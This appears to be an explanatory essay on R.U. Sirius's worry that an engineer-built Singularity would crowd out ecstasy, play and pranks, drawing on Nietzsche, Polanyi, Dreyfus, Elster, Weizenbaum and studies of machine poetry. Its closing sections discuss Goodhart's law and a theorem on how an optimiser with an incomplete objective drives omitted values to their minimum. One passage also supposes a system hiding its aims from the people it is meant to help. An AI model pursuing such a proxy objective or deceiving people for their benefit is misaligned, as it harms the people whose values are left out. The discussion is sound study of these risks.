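# Would a Singularity Built on Engineering Values Crowd Out Non-Rational Human Experience?

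## The worry and where it comes from

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and transforms life beyond prediction. The idea developed among mathematicians, computer scientists and science fiction writers, who mostly hope it will bring longer lives, sharper minds and solved problems. In October 2012, the American writer R.U. Sirius (the pen name of Ken Goffman) left a conference on the subject worried that a future designed by engineers might have no room for ecstasy, play, pranks and other parts of life that make no sense to a planner.

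Sirius knew the people he was complaining about. He had co-published *Mondo 2000*, a magazine of early digital culture, and he was the first editor of *h+*, the magazine of the transhumanist organisation Humanity Plus. In *R.U. Sirius and Jay Cornell, Transcendence*, an online conversation hosted by Lebkowsky (2015), Sirius recalled that the organisation's chairman approached him about the job at a party at the investor Peter Thiel's mansion, before an earlier conference in the same series. He was out of work and said yes. He also said that in some ways he had never joined the movement.

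### An afternoon at the summit

The conference was the Singularity Summit, an annual event that the inventor Ray Kurzweil, Thiel and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute) founded in 2006, according to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*. The 2012 meeting took place on 13 and 14 October at the Masonic Center in San Francisco, and MIRI's *November 2012 Newsletter* (2012) gives the attendance as over 600. Sirius spent one afternoon there and wrote about it in an essay called "Steal This Singularity". The Kurzweil Library's *Steal This Singularity* (2012), dated 18 October, is a shortened version, and IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, carries a fuller one.

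When a reporter from The Verge asked Sirius that evening what he thought, he said it had been pretty interesting, and noticed only later how faint the praise was. Driving home with his partner Eve, he took a wrong turn and ended up driving slowly through Chinatown. Old women were inspecting vegetables outside the shops, and a group of older men stood talking on a corner. He didn't think he saw anybody smiling, but he felt that people were enjoying their usual Saturday evening.

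At home, Sirius watched *I'm Still Here*, Casey Affleck's film about the actor Joaquin Phoenix, who appears to throw away his career to become a rapper. Phoenix raps badly, behaves worse, and never reveals whether he is joking. In Sirius's favourite scene, Phoenix plays his terrible recordings to the producer Sean Combs, who can't tell whether Phoenix is staging a hoax, having a breakdown or seriously trying to hire him. Sirius didn't think the film was all that good, and he found no purpose in it beyond seeing what would happen. But when he went to bed, he realised that he couldn't remember anything he had heard at the summit.

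This is weak evidence, since it is one man's memory of one afternoon. The contrast is also imperfect, because choosing vegetables is rational, so Chinatown can't represent the non-rational the way the Phoenix film does. But in both the street and the film, nobody is trying to improve the human condition.

His more direct complaints are about what the summit lacked. He noticed no role for artists. Sex seemed "almost unmentionable", and heightened states of consciousness such as ecstasy and rapture seemed to be left out. He also told a story about Kurzweil, whom he had once interviewed for *h+*. When Sirius suggested that utopia might involve people feeling good and being happy, Kurzweil at once pictured people lying around on a permanent morphine-like high. This is Sirius's account, told to make a point, and Kurzweil might remember it differently.

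### The terms

The word "Singularity" has a strict sense and a loose one. In the strict sense, which Chalmers (2010) sets out in *The Singularity*, machines become more intelligent than humans, and each generation of machines then builds a more intelligent one, resulting in an "intelligence explosion". The loose sense is older. *Technological singularity*, Wikipedia's article as it stood in 2014, quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who spoke in the 1950s of accelerating technology after which human affairs could not continue as we know them. He did not make this depend on intelligent machines. Sirius uses both senses in the same essay. Early on he calls the word a buzzword for a future radically transformed by technology, but by the end his argument depends on whether superior machine minds arrive.

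Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond the present limits of the human body, mind and lifespan. It doesn't require a Singularity. Sirius told Lebkowsky that nearly all Singularity believers were transhumanists, but that most of the transhumanists he had observed did not believe in it.

Engineering values are a preference for deciding what is good by explicit goals, measurement, efficiency and control. The phrase describes an outlook that many engineers don't hold outside work. Sirius's ruder term for it is the "programming/engineering monkey-mind".

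Non-rational experience is experience that people neither seek nor justify by reasons, such as dancing until three in the morning because the band is good. Irrational experience is contrary to reason. In the discussion under *Communicating rationality to the public*, the transcript of a talk by the rationality teacher Julia Galef, one commenter distinguishes emotions that are epistemically irrational from those that are instrumentally irrational. A fear that rests on a false belief is epistemically irrational, and a rage that wrecks what the angry person wants is instrumentally irrational. Dancing until three is usually neither. The worry is that a defender of reason who promises to remove only the irrational would remove the non-rational too.

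Non-rational human experience might disappear without anybody banning it. Crowding out happens when one thing shrinks because another takes its time, resources, status or social support.

### The argument in four premises

Sirius wrote a provocation, and he did not number his steps. But his central sentence, that the engineering mind should not be allowed to "instantiate its limited idea of humanity" on humanity, together with his call for spaces outside the engineers' "totalizing grasp", comes to something like this:

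1. The people who build the technology hold a narrow picture of what humans are and what is good for them.
2. They build that picture into what they make.
3. What they make comes to govern everything, so that no part of life stays outside it.
4. Whatever nobody can put into code does not survive this.

All four claims have to hold for the conclusion to follow, and they are of different kinds. The claim that the builders are narrow is about the psychology of a particular group, and one could check it by asking them. Even if they are narrow, it doesn't follow that they build their narrowness into their products. Leo Fender never learned to play the guitar, yet a good deal of rock music depends on his electric guitars. Builders' beliefs can still affect what they make, though. In a passage of *You Are Not a Gadget* reproduced by Powell's, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier writes that people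 who think the Singularity is close may stop designing technology to serve humans and prepare for the Singularity instead. On that account the harm comes from neglect and doesn't require any engineer to have a theory of what humans are.

The worry depends mostly on the premise that the system would govern everything. A narrow product among many does little damage, since people who dislike it can go elsewhere. The feared damage requires a system that nobody can leave, or one that sets the terms under which all the alternatives operate. "Uncodable" also covers several distinct claims, which need to be separated before anyone can say whether what code can't capture would survive.

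Sirius says the neglect of odd and subjective experience may hardly matter if technology stops short of the Singularity. If we build tools that amplify and enhance us, rather than silicon minds that replace us or dominate our biological brains once inside us, he sees reasonable hope for "a diversity of mindstyles". Some people would refine their rationality in communities like Less Wrong, a web forum devoted to that pursuit. Others would live in an endless Burning Man, the Nevada desert festival of art and costume. Most would spend some time in both.

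He asks which human traits superior minds would overwhelm if they do arrive, even if we merge with them. Would anybody still dance themselves into ecstasy to James Brown? What would become of the traits that gave us Arthur Rimbaud, Salvador Dalí and Bob Dylan, people who, as he puts it, make no sense? He never quite asserts that superior minds would destroy these things. He also does not argue for his more hopeful claim, that tools which merely amplify would protect variety. That claim is not obvious, because a tool can amplify some ways of living much more than others.

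### The dancing star and the last man

His last question is what Nietzsche meant by writing that one must still have chaos within oneself to give birth to a dancing star. Sirius leaves it open, but there is a fair answer in the passage the line comes from.

The last man appears in the prologue of Nietzsche's *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* (1883). The prophet Zarathustra has come down from his mountain and told a crowd in a marketplace about the overman, who would stand to humans as humans stand to apes. When they laugh at him, he appeals to their pride by describing the most contemptible creature he can imagine, the last man. He says his listeners still have chaos in them, but a time is coming when human beings will give birth to no more stars. The last man asks what love, creation, longing and a star are, and blinks. He has left the places where life was hard. He still works as a pastime, but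 takes care that it doesn't strain him. He takes a little poison now and then for pleasant dreams. Everybody wants the same and is the same, and anybody who feels differently goes to the madhouse voluntarily. "We have invented happiness," say the last men. The crowd interrupts, begs Zarathustra to turn them into last men, and tells him he can keep his overman.

In this story, people willingly give up chaos because they prefer comfort, and they cheer when somebody offers them the exchange. This leads to Sirius's conclusion without relying on his premises, since it requires neither a narrow builder nor a system that governs everything. It may also be the more plausible explanation. Technology that gives people what they ask for could produce the same result without any engineer intending harm.

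The passage is also awkward for Sirius. Kurzweil's horror at a population on morphine, if he expressed it, is close to Zarathustra's contempt for the little poison and the pleasant dreams. Sirius replied in his essay that billions of ambitious people armed with Singularity technology frightened him more than billions in an opiated haze, though he thought there were other options. Nietzsche also values chaos because a star comes of it, whereas Sirius admired the Phoenix hoax for leading nowhere. Someone could defend art, invention and great passion on Nietzsche's grounds without being able to defend a pointless prank.

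### How narrow was the summit?

The programme partly supports Sirius's view. Judging by their titles, none of the seventeen items MIRI lists for 2012 was about art or sex. The audience was also unsurprising. A report that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted describes engineers from Google and IBM, hedge fund analysts and defence contractors, who had paid $795 for a two-day pass.

According to the same report, though, the discussion kept drifting towards large unanswerable questions. Its main example is Galef, then president of the Center for Applied Rationality, a group that teaches decision-making techniques. In her talk on the first day, she showed a still from *Blade Runner* in which the artificial human Roy, near the end of his short programmed life, cradles a white dove. She said his death is moving because he still feels that his life has meaning and that he has, "for lack of a better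 word", a soul. People are in his position, she said, because they have learned from science that they are survival machines that DNA built to copy itself. A blogger's summary of the talks, *Singularity Summit 2012* (2012), also records her remark that "the genes don't care about us". Galef, at least, took subjective experience seriously. It is unclear whether Sirius was in the room for her talk.

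Galef made a fuller case about reason and emotion the previous year in a talk, "The Straw Vulcan", transcribed in *Communicating rationality to the public*. A Straw Vulcan is a supposedly logical character, like Mr. Spock in *Star Trek*, written to make logic look foolish. Clearer Thinking's *Learn why Star Trek's Mr. Spock is not very rational* (2015) describes the view she was criticising as the myth that rationality and emotion are opposites. She argued that people need emotions to have goals at all, and she rejected the idea that a rational person values only what can be counted, such as money or productivity. The curriculum for her organisation's November 2012 workshop, which MIRI advertised, also included when to trust your gut and when to trust your head.

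So the charge that rationalists despise feeling fails, at least against Galef, but a smaller charge survives. In Galef's picture, feelings supply the goals and reason inspects them, and the commenter who sorted irrational emotions into kinds concluded that people should steer by their "rationality-filtered emotional desires". It is hard to see how this filter would apply to a prank. The psychologist Steven Pinker's summit talk raises a similar difficulty. He suggested that fiction and drama may have widened people's empathy and reduced their taste for cruelty, so he valued the arts for a result. In *Who's Afraid of First Movers?*, Vinge (2012), the one prize-winning novelist on the programme, spoke about computers as external supplements to the brain. The arts and the emotions therefore came up at the summit mostly as causes of something else or as data, which is somewhat narrow, but less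 so than Sirius described.

A technology conference is a poor sample of what its speakers care about, because they are there to talk about technology. Sirius partly concedes this. He admits the risk in implying that an engineering bias underlies the whole movement, and guesses that some clever transhumanist has already answered him. In 2015 he told Lebkowsky only that a few transhumanists refuse to read fiction, and in the same conversation his co-author Jay Cornell was ready to bet that every transhumanist had read science fiction.

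### What Sirius said later

Sirius kept using the title *Steal This Singularity* but dropped most of its literal meaning. He pitched a book under that title, but the publisher feared readers wouldn't understand it and asked him to explain transhumanism instead. In an undated addendum on the Mondo 2000 site, he writes that the project has "almost nothing to do" with machines becoming smarter than people; he just likes the name. It comes from *Steal This Book*, a 1971 manual for living off the leftovers of a rich society by Abbie Hoffman, leader of the radical pranksters called the Yippies.

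The addendum changes the argument more than its tone suggests. If superior minds are beside the point, so is the reassurance that we might stop short of building them. What remains is his political theme from before the summit, that big capital and authoritarian government should not dominate the future and that technology alone will not prevent this. He also traces the computer hackers to the phone phreaks, who tricked the telephone network into giving free calls, and the phone phreaks to the Yippies. By his account, Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak funded the start of Apple by selling the phreaks' illegal blue boxes. He calls this ground "solid-if-hallucinatory". Even if only half of this history is right, engineers and tricksters were for a while the same people, so the sharp line he drew between them in 2012 looks doubtful.

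By 2024 he was using AI himself. He told the music and culture magazine The Tonearm that he preferred to "remain ambiguous" about technology and liked working with GPT, OpenAI's language model. He regarded it as remix culture, like sampling in music, and thought it legitimate when artists mess around with it. He accepted writers' and artists' objections to the big companies that make money from it and to people who do bad work with it. He was also gentler on transhumanism than he had been in 2012. He said it had always included people who wanted to extend humanism and people who wanted to leave the sorry human specimen behind, and that often the same person wanted both.

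## What it means to say an experience cannot be coded

Sirius's conclusion depends on the premise that whatever nobody can put into code will not survive. But "cannot be coded" can mean several things. His own example is someone dancing themselves into ecstasy to James Brown. A person who calls this non-codable might mean that nobody could write down rules for doing it, that the dancer couldn't describe it, or that nobody reaches that state by trying. They might also mean that a planner would ruin the night by arranging it, or that a machine could arrange it but shouldn't. Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the others, and the claims imply very different things about a very intelligent machine.

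### Nobody can write it as rules

The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". He gave the example of driving, a skill that a thorough schooling in the theory of the motorcar can't replace. Philosophers call such knowledge tacit. The economist David Autor, in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), gave the observation its current name and argued that it foretold much of the history of computerisation. For decades, programmers could automate a task only if somebody could state the steps, which is why computers did payrolls long before they could recognise a face.

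The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) used a similar idea to criticize AI research in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, had predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would write music that critics found aesthetically valuable. Dreyfus pointed out that the chess program Simon had helped write lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. He thought such programs left out three things that people do all the time: keep a vague awareness of what they aren't attending to, pick out what is essential in a problem, and tolerate ambiguity.

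In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) gave a better argument, which he credited to his brother Stuart. A beginner at chess follows rules about material and control of the centre. With experience, the player starts to see whole situations, such as a weakness on the king's side, and a grandmaster sees at once what to do. Critics replied that the grandmaster must still be following rules unconsciously, since nobody had another explanation of intelligent behaviour. Dreyfus compared this to saying that anyone who learned to cycle with training wheels now rides on invisible ones.

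This is a good argument about people. Extending it to machines requires the premise that a machine can only follow rules somebody has written for it, and by 1992 Dreyfus knew this was false. The designer of a neural network supplies example inputs with the right outputs, and a procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs match. Nobody writes a rule that connects the features of the input to the answer. Dreyfus had already written in 1965 that progress on the harder kinds of intelligence would have to wait for a different kind of computer, of which the brain was the only existing prototype.

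A neural network is a program and does follow rules, but they are rules of arithmetic. They have nothing to do with poems or dancing, just as the chemistry of a dancer's brain has nothing to do with James Brown in particular. Polanyi's claim was about rules for the activity itself, which he thought people couldn't state.

Dreyfus still expected little from networks. He retold a story, possibly apocryphal, about an army network that seemed to have learned to spot tanks among trees but had actually learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. He argued that a network will generalise as people do only if it shares their sense of what is relevant. He also considered reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward, and noted that one such program already played backgammon as well as a good tournament player. But somebody has to write the rule for the reward,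 and he didn't think anybody had such a rule for living a human life. He concluded that substantial progress was highly unlikely in the foreseeable future. That forecast has held up poorly, but his point about reward still applies whenever a system pursues an objective that omits something people value.

Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that most human values are implicit, so nobody can program them explicitly, but that language models absorb them from the text people write. How fully they absorb these values is an open question, but people's inability to state something is no longer a reason to think a machine can't learn it.

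### Machine poems, stories and jokes

If machines could not acquire tacit skill, poetry should be among the last things they managed. Tohar, Hayat and Leshem (2026), in *Creating a digital poet*, ran a seven-month poetry workshop for GPT-4, a language model from 2023. In each session they introduced a poetic principle, had the model draft poems in Hebrew, criticised the drafts and asked for revisions, all without retraining it. Afterwards, 50 humanities students and graduates each read three of its poems and three by established poets, and judged whether a human or a machine had written each one. The readers labelled the poets' work human 54% of the time and the model's 52%, about what guessing would produce. The researchers chose which of the model's poems to use, partly to reduce near-duplicates, so the readers didn't see its typical output.

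The workshop's model wrote coherent free verse, but Tohar and colleagues' main failure was that they could not teach it to maintain classical rhyme and metre. These are the parts of poetry that come closest to explicit rules, so one would expect the opposite result if machines could only do what rules describe.

But failing to spot a machine is weaker evidence than it looks. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* describes an earlier, loosely controlled experiment in which about 65% of readers couldn't identify the origin of poems, some of which came from rule-based programs such as RACTER.

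If programs like those described in this 2025 review could pass as human, readers must supply much of the meaning themselves. Readers also mistake human poems for machine work. In *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (2026), a panel of 16 people who knew English poetry did so 57.5% of the time.

Readers' preferences are more informative, because readers have to judge one text better than another. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked three AI models and graduates of leading American writing programmes to write excerpts in the styles of 50 celebrated authors. Readers then compared the excerpts in pairs without knowing who wrote them. When the models had only instructions and a few examples, expert readers strongly preferred the human excerpts. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports that, by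 majority vote, the experts preferred the human writing on quality in 82.7% of what look like the same comparisons.

The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT, training it further on the complete works of individual authors, and the experts now preferred its excerpts. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate a 74% chance that an expert would prefer the AI excerpt on style and a 58% chance on quality. The model learned from examples, so nobody had to write rules describing what makes Annie Ernaux's style distinctive. However, the excerpts ran to 450 words at most and all imitated existing authors, so the experiment doesn't show that a machine could be the next Rimbaud.

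Newer models don't close the gap between machine and human poems by themselves. In *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (2026), five Korean literature majors ranked poems by how naturally they read as human work and put unguided GPT-5.2 poems well below human ones. When the researchers guided the model with measurable features of poetic form, its poems no longer differed significantly from the human ones. With five judges, this doesn't establish that the guided poems were as good as the human ones.

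A literary prize may have provided an unplanned test. In the New Statesman's *Art against the machine* (2026), a heavy user of AI systems claims that a machine wrote a story that won a regional award in the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Readers and judges had cut 7,806 entries to five winners, according to The Free Press' *Did AI Write This Prizewinning Story?* (2026). Pangram, a program that detects AI text, labelled the story entirely AI-written, while the prize's organisers said every shortlisted writer had denied using AI. Pangram never flagged a human excerpt in the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, so its verdict carries some weight, but it can't settle a single case. The accuser also thought the story was bad, and quoted its description of a girl who "smiled like sunrise over a sink". If the accusation is right, a machine can win over a panel of judges, which doesn't necessarily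 mean it can write well.

The evidence on humour is much thinner. *HumorRank* (2026) compares nine models with each other, mostly using other AI models as judges. In *On the Wings of Imagination* (2026), 12 people gave the best machine method for writing cartoon captions 3.51 out of 5, about halfway between "moderately funny" and "funny", but the method was compared only with other machine methods. Success is also hard to define, since three human judges in *HumorGen* (2026) agreed on only 31.7% of the pairs of jokes they compared. These results leave open whether a machine can match a good comedian.

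The lack of rules for writing something doesn't mean a machine can't write it, at least for verse and short fiction. This doesn't show that a machine feels anything when it writes about grief. But Sirius was worried about human dancers, and what matters for them is whether a powerful system could take account of what they are doing. A system that learns from examples doesn't have to ignore dancing just because nobody can write a manual for it.

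### Nobody can put it into words

The American psychologist and philosopher William James listed four marks of a mystical state in *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902). The state is ineffable, meaning the person who has it can't adequately describe it to others. It has what James called a noetic quality, meaning it feels like knowledge and not just emotion. It is transient, rarely lasting more than an hour or two, and passive, in that the person feels as if their own will has stopped working. James thought the first two marks were enough to make a state mystical, and that the other two usually came with them.

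Engineers can't write a specification for an experience that nobody can describe, but they may still be able to cause it. James knew this from his own case, because he had inhaled nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, and he discussed its effects in the same lectures. A dentist can give a patient the gas without any idea of what the patient will feel.

Psilocybin, the active drug in magic mushrooms, gives a cleaner test. In 2006, Roland Griffiths and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University reported giving 36 volunteers a high dose of psilocybin and, in a separate session, the stimulant methylphenidate. By the researchers' criteria, 22 of the 36 had a complete mystical experience after psilocybin and 4 did after methylphenidate. The questionnaire they used covers ineffability. So in most volunteers, the researchers caused a state that people say they can't describe, and they didn't need a description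 to do it.

The drug didn't produce the experience by itself. The volunteers were religiously or spiritually active and the researchers prepared them carefully, yet 14 of them still fell short of the full experience. A believer might also object that a drug can produce the feeling of meeting God without the meeting. That may be right, but the objection is about whether the experience is true and doesn't make it any harder to cause.

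Something similar, though milder, happens with pictures. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether humans or AI had made each of 50 pictures. The median person got 60% right, and AI had made the two pictures that people most often named as their favourite. People were 22 percentage points more likely to believe a human had made a picture if it was their favourite. They may have treated being moved as a sign that somebody meant to move them, or they may have enjoyed a picture more because they already thought it was human. The study can't separate these explanations. Either way, image generators can move people without anyone first explaining what being moved is like, although the generators learned from pictures by people who knew.

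Ineffability does leave one difficulty, because someone who has never had the experience can't check directly whether they have produced a rich version or a thin one. They have to rely on people's reports, behavior and brain activity. A superintelligence with no experiences of its own would be in the same position, however good it was at producing them in people. It might produce states that score well on every questionnaire but lack something nobody had managed to mention.

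### Nobody gets it by aiming at it

The Norwegian political theorist Jon Elster had a different obstacle in mind when he wrote about "states that are essentially by-products", first in an essay of 1981 and then in his book *Sour Grapes* (1983). These are states that people can reach only while doing something else, because trying to reach them gets in the way. Sleep is a familiar example for anyone who has lain awake trying to fall asleep. For spontaneity, the argument goes roughly like this:

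1. Acting spontaneously means acting without monitoring oneself.
2. Bringing something about on purpose means keeping the goal in mind and checking whether one's actions are achieving it.
3. So someone who tries to be spontaneous has to monitor themselves for signs of spontaneity.
4. This monitoring is exactly what spontaneity rules out, so the attempt defeats itself.

The argument is sound, but it only rules out aiming directly at the state while trying to be in it. People often reach such states indirectly. Somebody who can't decide to be spontaneous can decide to go to a party, have two beers and stand near the friends who make them forget themselves. Elster discussed these indirect methods and saw that they work better for some states than for others. Someone who sets out to acquire a belief for its benefits, for example, may also have to forget that this was why they acquired it.

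An even easier way around this is for somebody else to aim at the experience. A DJ can spend the whole night trying to produce ecstasy on the dance floor without the dancers having to think about it at all. Elster's argument therefore applies mostly to what people can do to themselves. A superintelligence would be in the DJ's position, and would probably be much better at choosing what produces the experience.

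But the aim can still get in the way of the experience if people find out about it. A dancer who knows that a system chose every song to bring on ecstasy may start checking whether it is working, and then Elster's problem returns. The system could avoid this by hiding its purpose, but that would mean deceiving the people it is meant to help.

Some experiences are incompatible with being pursued for a particular aim, whether or not anyone discovers that aim. *Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) argues that a friendship pursued for its social utility is no longer a friendship. It also draws on the anthropologist Marcel Mauss's work on gifts, in which a return gift has to come after a delay because repaying at once would turn the gift into a transaction. Outsiders can still do quite a lot. A host can introduce two people in the hope that they will become friends without spoiling the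 friendship, as long as they come to like each other for their own reasons, which the host can't supply.

### It loses its point when somebody licenses it or makes it efficient

An act is deviant only if it breaks a norm. If a school announces a day for silly costumes, a pupil who wears one isn't deviating from anything. This is a point of logic, so no amount of intelligence can change it. But most people live under many norms at once, and a city council can license an act that a person's family still disapproves of. To abolish deviance by permitting it, a system would have to eliminate disapproval as well as prohibition.

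The philosopher Bernard Suits made a related point about games in *The Grasshopper* (1978), where his short definition of playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could get the ball into the hole more efficiently by carrying it there, but accepts rules that forbid this because they make golf possible. Removing the obstacle would abolish the game. The definition covers a large part of play, but not all of it, since a child who spins until she is dizzy isn't overcoming an obstacle.

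Even so, games look fairly safe. People still play chess, though IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, because they never needed chess to be played efficiently. Suits imagined a utopia in which machines did all the necessary work and only games were left to do, but he was less sure that people would like it. At the end of the book, the Grasshopper envisions utopians who can't bear to think they are only playing and who persuade themselves that their work is needed.

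Real stakes are harder to preserve than artificial obstacles. Schmer-Galunder retells the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's account of Balinese cockfights, where a man may bet much of his annual income at even odds on a bird that is clearly outmatched. He does this to show loyalty and save face, though by ordinary standards it is a terrible bet. If a helpful system quietly refunded his losses, he would have more money, but the gesture would be worthless because he would have given up nothing to make it.

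A prank shows how the various losses come apart. Suppose a system looks after the wellbeing of a woman called Anna. It predicts that a harmless prank would cheer her up after a dull month, so it arranges for every spoon in her office kitchen to disappear on Tuesday at ten, when she has no meetings, and for a single enormous ladle to appear in their place. What happens next depends on what Anna knows:

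- If the system asks for her consent and tells her the time, she has an appointment with a ladle. The surprise is gone.
- If she never finds out, she laughs as much as she would at any other prank. Judged by her experience alone, nothing is missing. But nobody has taken a liberty with her. A colleague who steals the spoons does it partly for his own amusement and risks making her angry, whereas the system has given her something closer to a vitamin.
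- If she finds out later, the damage spreads. The next time a colleague hides her stapler, she will wonder whether the system scheduled that too. Scheduled pranks can therefore spoil unscheduled ones, even though nobody has banned anything.

Benevolence and planning don't ruin every experience. Friends organise surprise parties for each other's benefit, and nobody thinks less of the party, because it is a kind of present. But a prank planned for its target's benefit loses its cheek. This is a smaller loss than some defenders of the non-rational suggest, though cheek is the part of a prank that Sirius admired.

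The system could instead leave Anna's colleagues alone and not warn her about the spoons. Real pranks could then happen, including cruel and unfunny ones. If the system allowed only the good ones, it would again be choosing her pranks for her. A superintelligence could understand this fully, but acting on it would take restraint, because it would have to accept some outcomes that it could have improved.

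### It could be coded but ought not to be

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum thought that arguments about what computers can't do missed the important question. In the 1960s, he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months but still asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Some psychiatrists suggested that programs like it could treat patients. These reactions alarmed him, and he explained why in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976).

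Weizenbaum's argument starts from a distinction between deciding, which a machine can do by calculation, and choosing, which takes judgment. He thought people acquire judgment by living a human life, with a body, a childhood and other people to love and lose. A computer might become very intelligent, but its history would be different, so its intelligence would be alien to many human problems. He concluded that computers shouldn't do certain jobs even if they can. He thought the clearest cases were those where a machine would replace a relationship of respect, understanding and love, and he called such uses obscene. When the AI pioneer John McCarthy asked what judges know that we can't tell a computer, Weizenbaum thought it would be wrong to give a computer the judge's job whatever the answer was.

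One argument is that nobody knows how to make computers wise, so we shouldn't give them tasks that need wisdom. This gets weaker if machines improve. A second argument, which doesn't depend on how good machines are, is that some things are worth having only from a person, because part of what we want is that somebody chose to give us their attention. Schmer-Galunder makes a compatible point when she says that going from "we value this" to "we should optimize for this" is a cultural choice. Many people would object to that choice in a friendship, though few do in logistics.

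Weizenbaum's disgust isn't much of an argument against somebody who doesn't share it. A lonely person who can't afford a therapist may find a machine much better than nothing, and telling them this is obscene doesn't help them. Anyone who wants to keep machines out of a part of life has to say what people will get instead and who will pay for it. His view is most convincing where the machine replaces a person who would otherwise have been there.

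Weizenbaum was writing about therapy and courts. Extending his argument to ecstasy and pranks seems natural, since a system would sometimes have to deceive people to produce these experiences for them. But a moral objection protects such experiences only if somebody acts on it. If machines couldn't handle some part of life, nobody would need to forbid their use there. The less one believes in technical limits, the more depends on whether the people in charge accept an argument like Weizenbaum's.

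### Which claims apply to a superintelligence

Only the claim about rules is mainly a claim about older software. The others apply to a superintelligence to different degrees.

| Why the experience "cannot be coded" | Older, rule-based software | A superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can write it as rules | Applies strongly, because programmers had to state every step | Barely applies, because machines already learn from examples what people can't state |
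| Nobody can put it into words | Applies, because programmers had no description to work from | Applies only to checking, since it could cause the state without knowing what the state is like |
| Nobody gets it by aiming at it | Applies to users who try to force the state on themselves with the software's help | Applies partly, since it could arrange the conditions, but people who learned of its aim might lose the state |
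| It loses its point when somebody licenses it or makes it efficient | Applies wherever the software removes the norm, the obstacle or the risk | Applies fully, and the remedy is restraint, not more intelligence |
| It could be coded but ought not to be | Applies, and Weizenbaum had such software in mind | Applies with more force, because fewer technical limits would stand in the way |

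## How an objective pushes out what it leaves out

A machine that has learned what dancing means to people could still bring about a world with very little dancing if its objective doesn't include dancing. Dancing takes up floor space, evenings and money, which the machine could use for the things its objective does include.

Schmer-Galunder retells the political scientist James Scott's account of eighteenth-century German foresters who wanted as much timber as possible. They planted trees at precise intervals and cleared the undergrowth because it took up space where timber could grow. This also eliminated the fruit, game, mushrooms and birds. Timber production rose, and the method became the world standard for the next century.

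### When a measure becomes a target

This kind of failure is usually called Goodhart's law. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces it to a remark Charles Goodhart made about monetary economics in 1975. Keith Hoskin reworded it, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Heylighen gives the example of teaching to the test. A maths test is some indication of how well a school's pupils understand maths, until teachers start drilling them for it. Pupils may then learn to pass without understanding, which makes the score inaccurate. Or they may really get better at maths, in hours that used to go to music. The score is then still accurate, but the school has lost something it never measured. Sirius worries mostly about this kind of loss.

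The saying gives no idea of how bad the damage gets, and sometimes there isn't any. Majka and El-Mhamdi treat a score as the true goal plus an error, and ask what happens to the goal as somebody selects for higher and higher scores. Imagine choosing a restaurant by its online rating:

- If the errors are modest, the top-rated restaurant is probably very good, even if the ratings can't separate the best from the second best. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign. They prove that when the goal and the error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more, the expected goal keeps rising with the score, although the correlation between the two falls to zero among the top scorers.
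- If a few restaurants at random buy thousands of fake reviews, the highest ratings mostly show who bought reviews, and choosing by rating is little better than choosing blindly.
- If the worst restaurants buy the most reviews, a very high rating is a reason to stay away. Majka and El-Mhamdi have a model of this too, in which large errors go with low values of the goal, and the expected goal falls towards its minimum as the score rises.

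*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) likewise finds that optimisation goes from useless to harmful as extreme errors become more common relative to extreme values of the goal. But in Majka and El-Mhamdi's harmful case, the goal falls faster when extreme errors are rarer. The harm therefore depends on how the error relates to the goal as well as on how large the error gets.

When an objective omits a value that competes for the same resources, pursuing the objective takes resources from that value. If schools raise their maths scores by taking hours from music, the highest scores go with the least music. A similar pattern appears when it is the bad restaurants that cheat to raise their scores.

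### Why the omitted value falls to the bottom

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a theorem about this situation. Their model has a human, a robot and these assumptions:

1. The human cares about a number of attributes of the world, and more of any of them is better.
2. Every attribute costs something, and resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one means less of another.
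3. The human gives the robot a score that depends on only some of the attributes.
4. The robot keeps changing the world until the score is as high as it can go.

Their first result is that if the world settles down, every attribute missing from the score ends up at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources on something the score counts, and get a higher score. The world would therefore not have settled yet.

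This might be tolerable if the lowest level isn't very low. The second result covers the case where it is. If pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough, the robot eventually takes the human's wellbeing below any given level. This holds for every method the robot might use and every incomplete set of attributes the human might choose.

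For example, a town divides twelve units of resources among work (w), health (h) and play (p). The true value of a division is ln(1+w) + ln(1+h) + ln(1+p), so each extra unit of something helps less than the one before. The best division gives four units to each. The town then has an optimiser choose the division by maximising only ln(1+w) + ln(1+h).

| What the optimiser does | Work, health, play | Its score | True value |
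|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the equal split alone | 4, 4, 4 | 3.22 | 4.83 |
| Spends everything on work and health | 6, 6, 0 | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Also runs play down below zero | 6.45, 6.45, −0.9 | 4.02 | 1.71 |
| Runs play down further | 6.495, 6.495, −0.99 | 4.03 | −0.58 |

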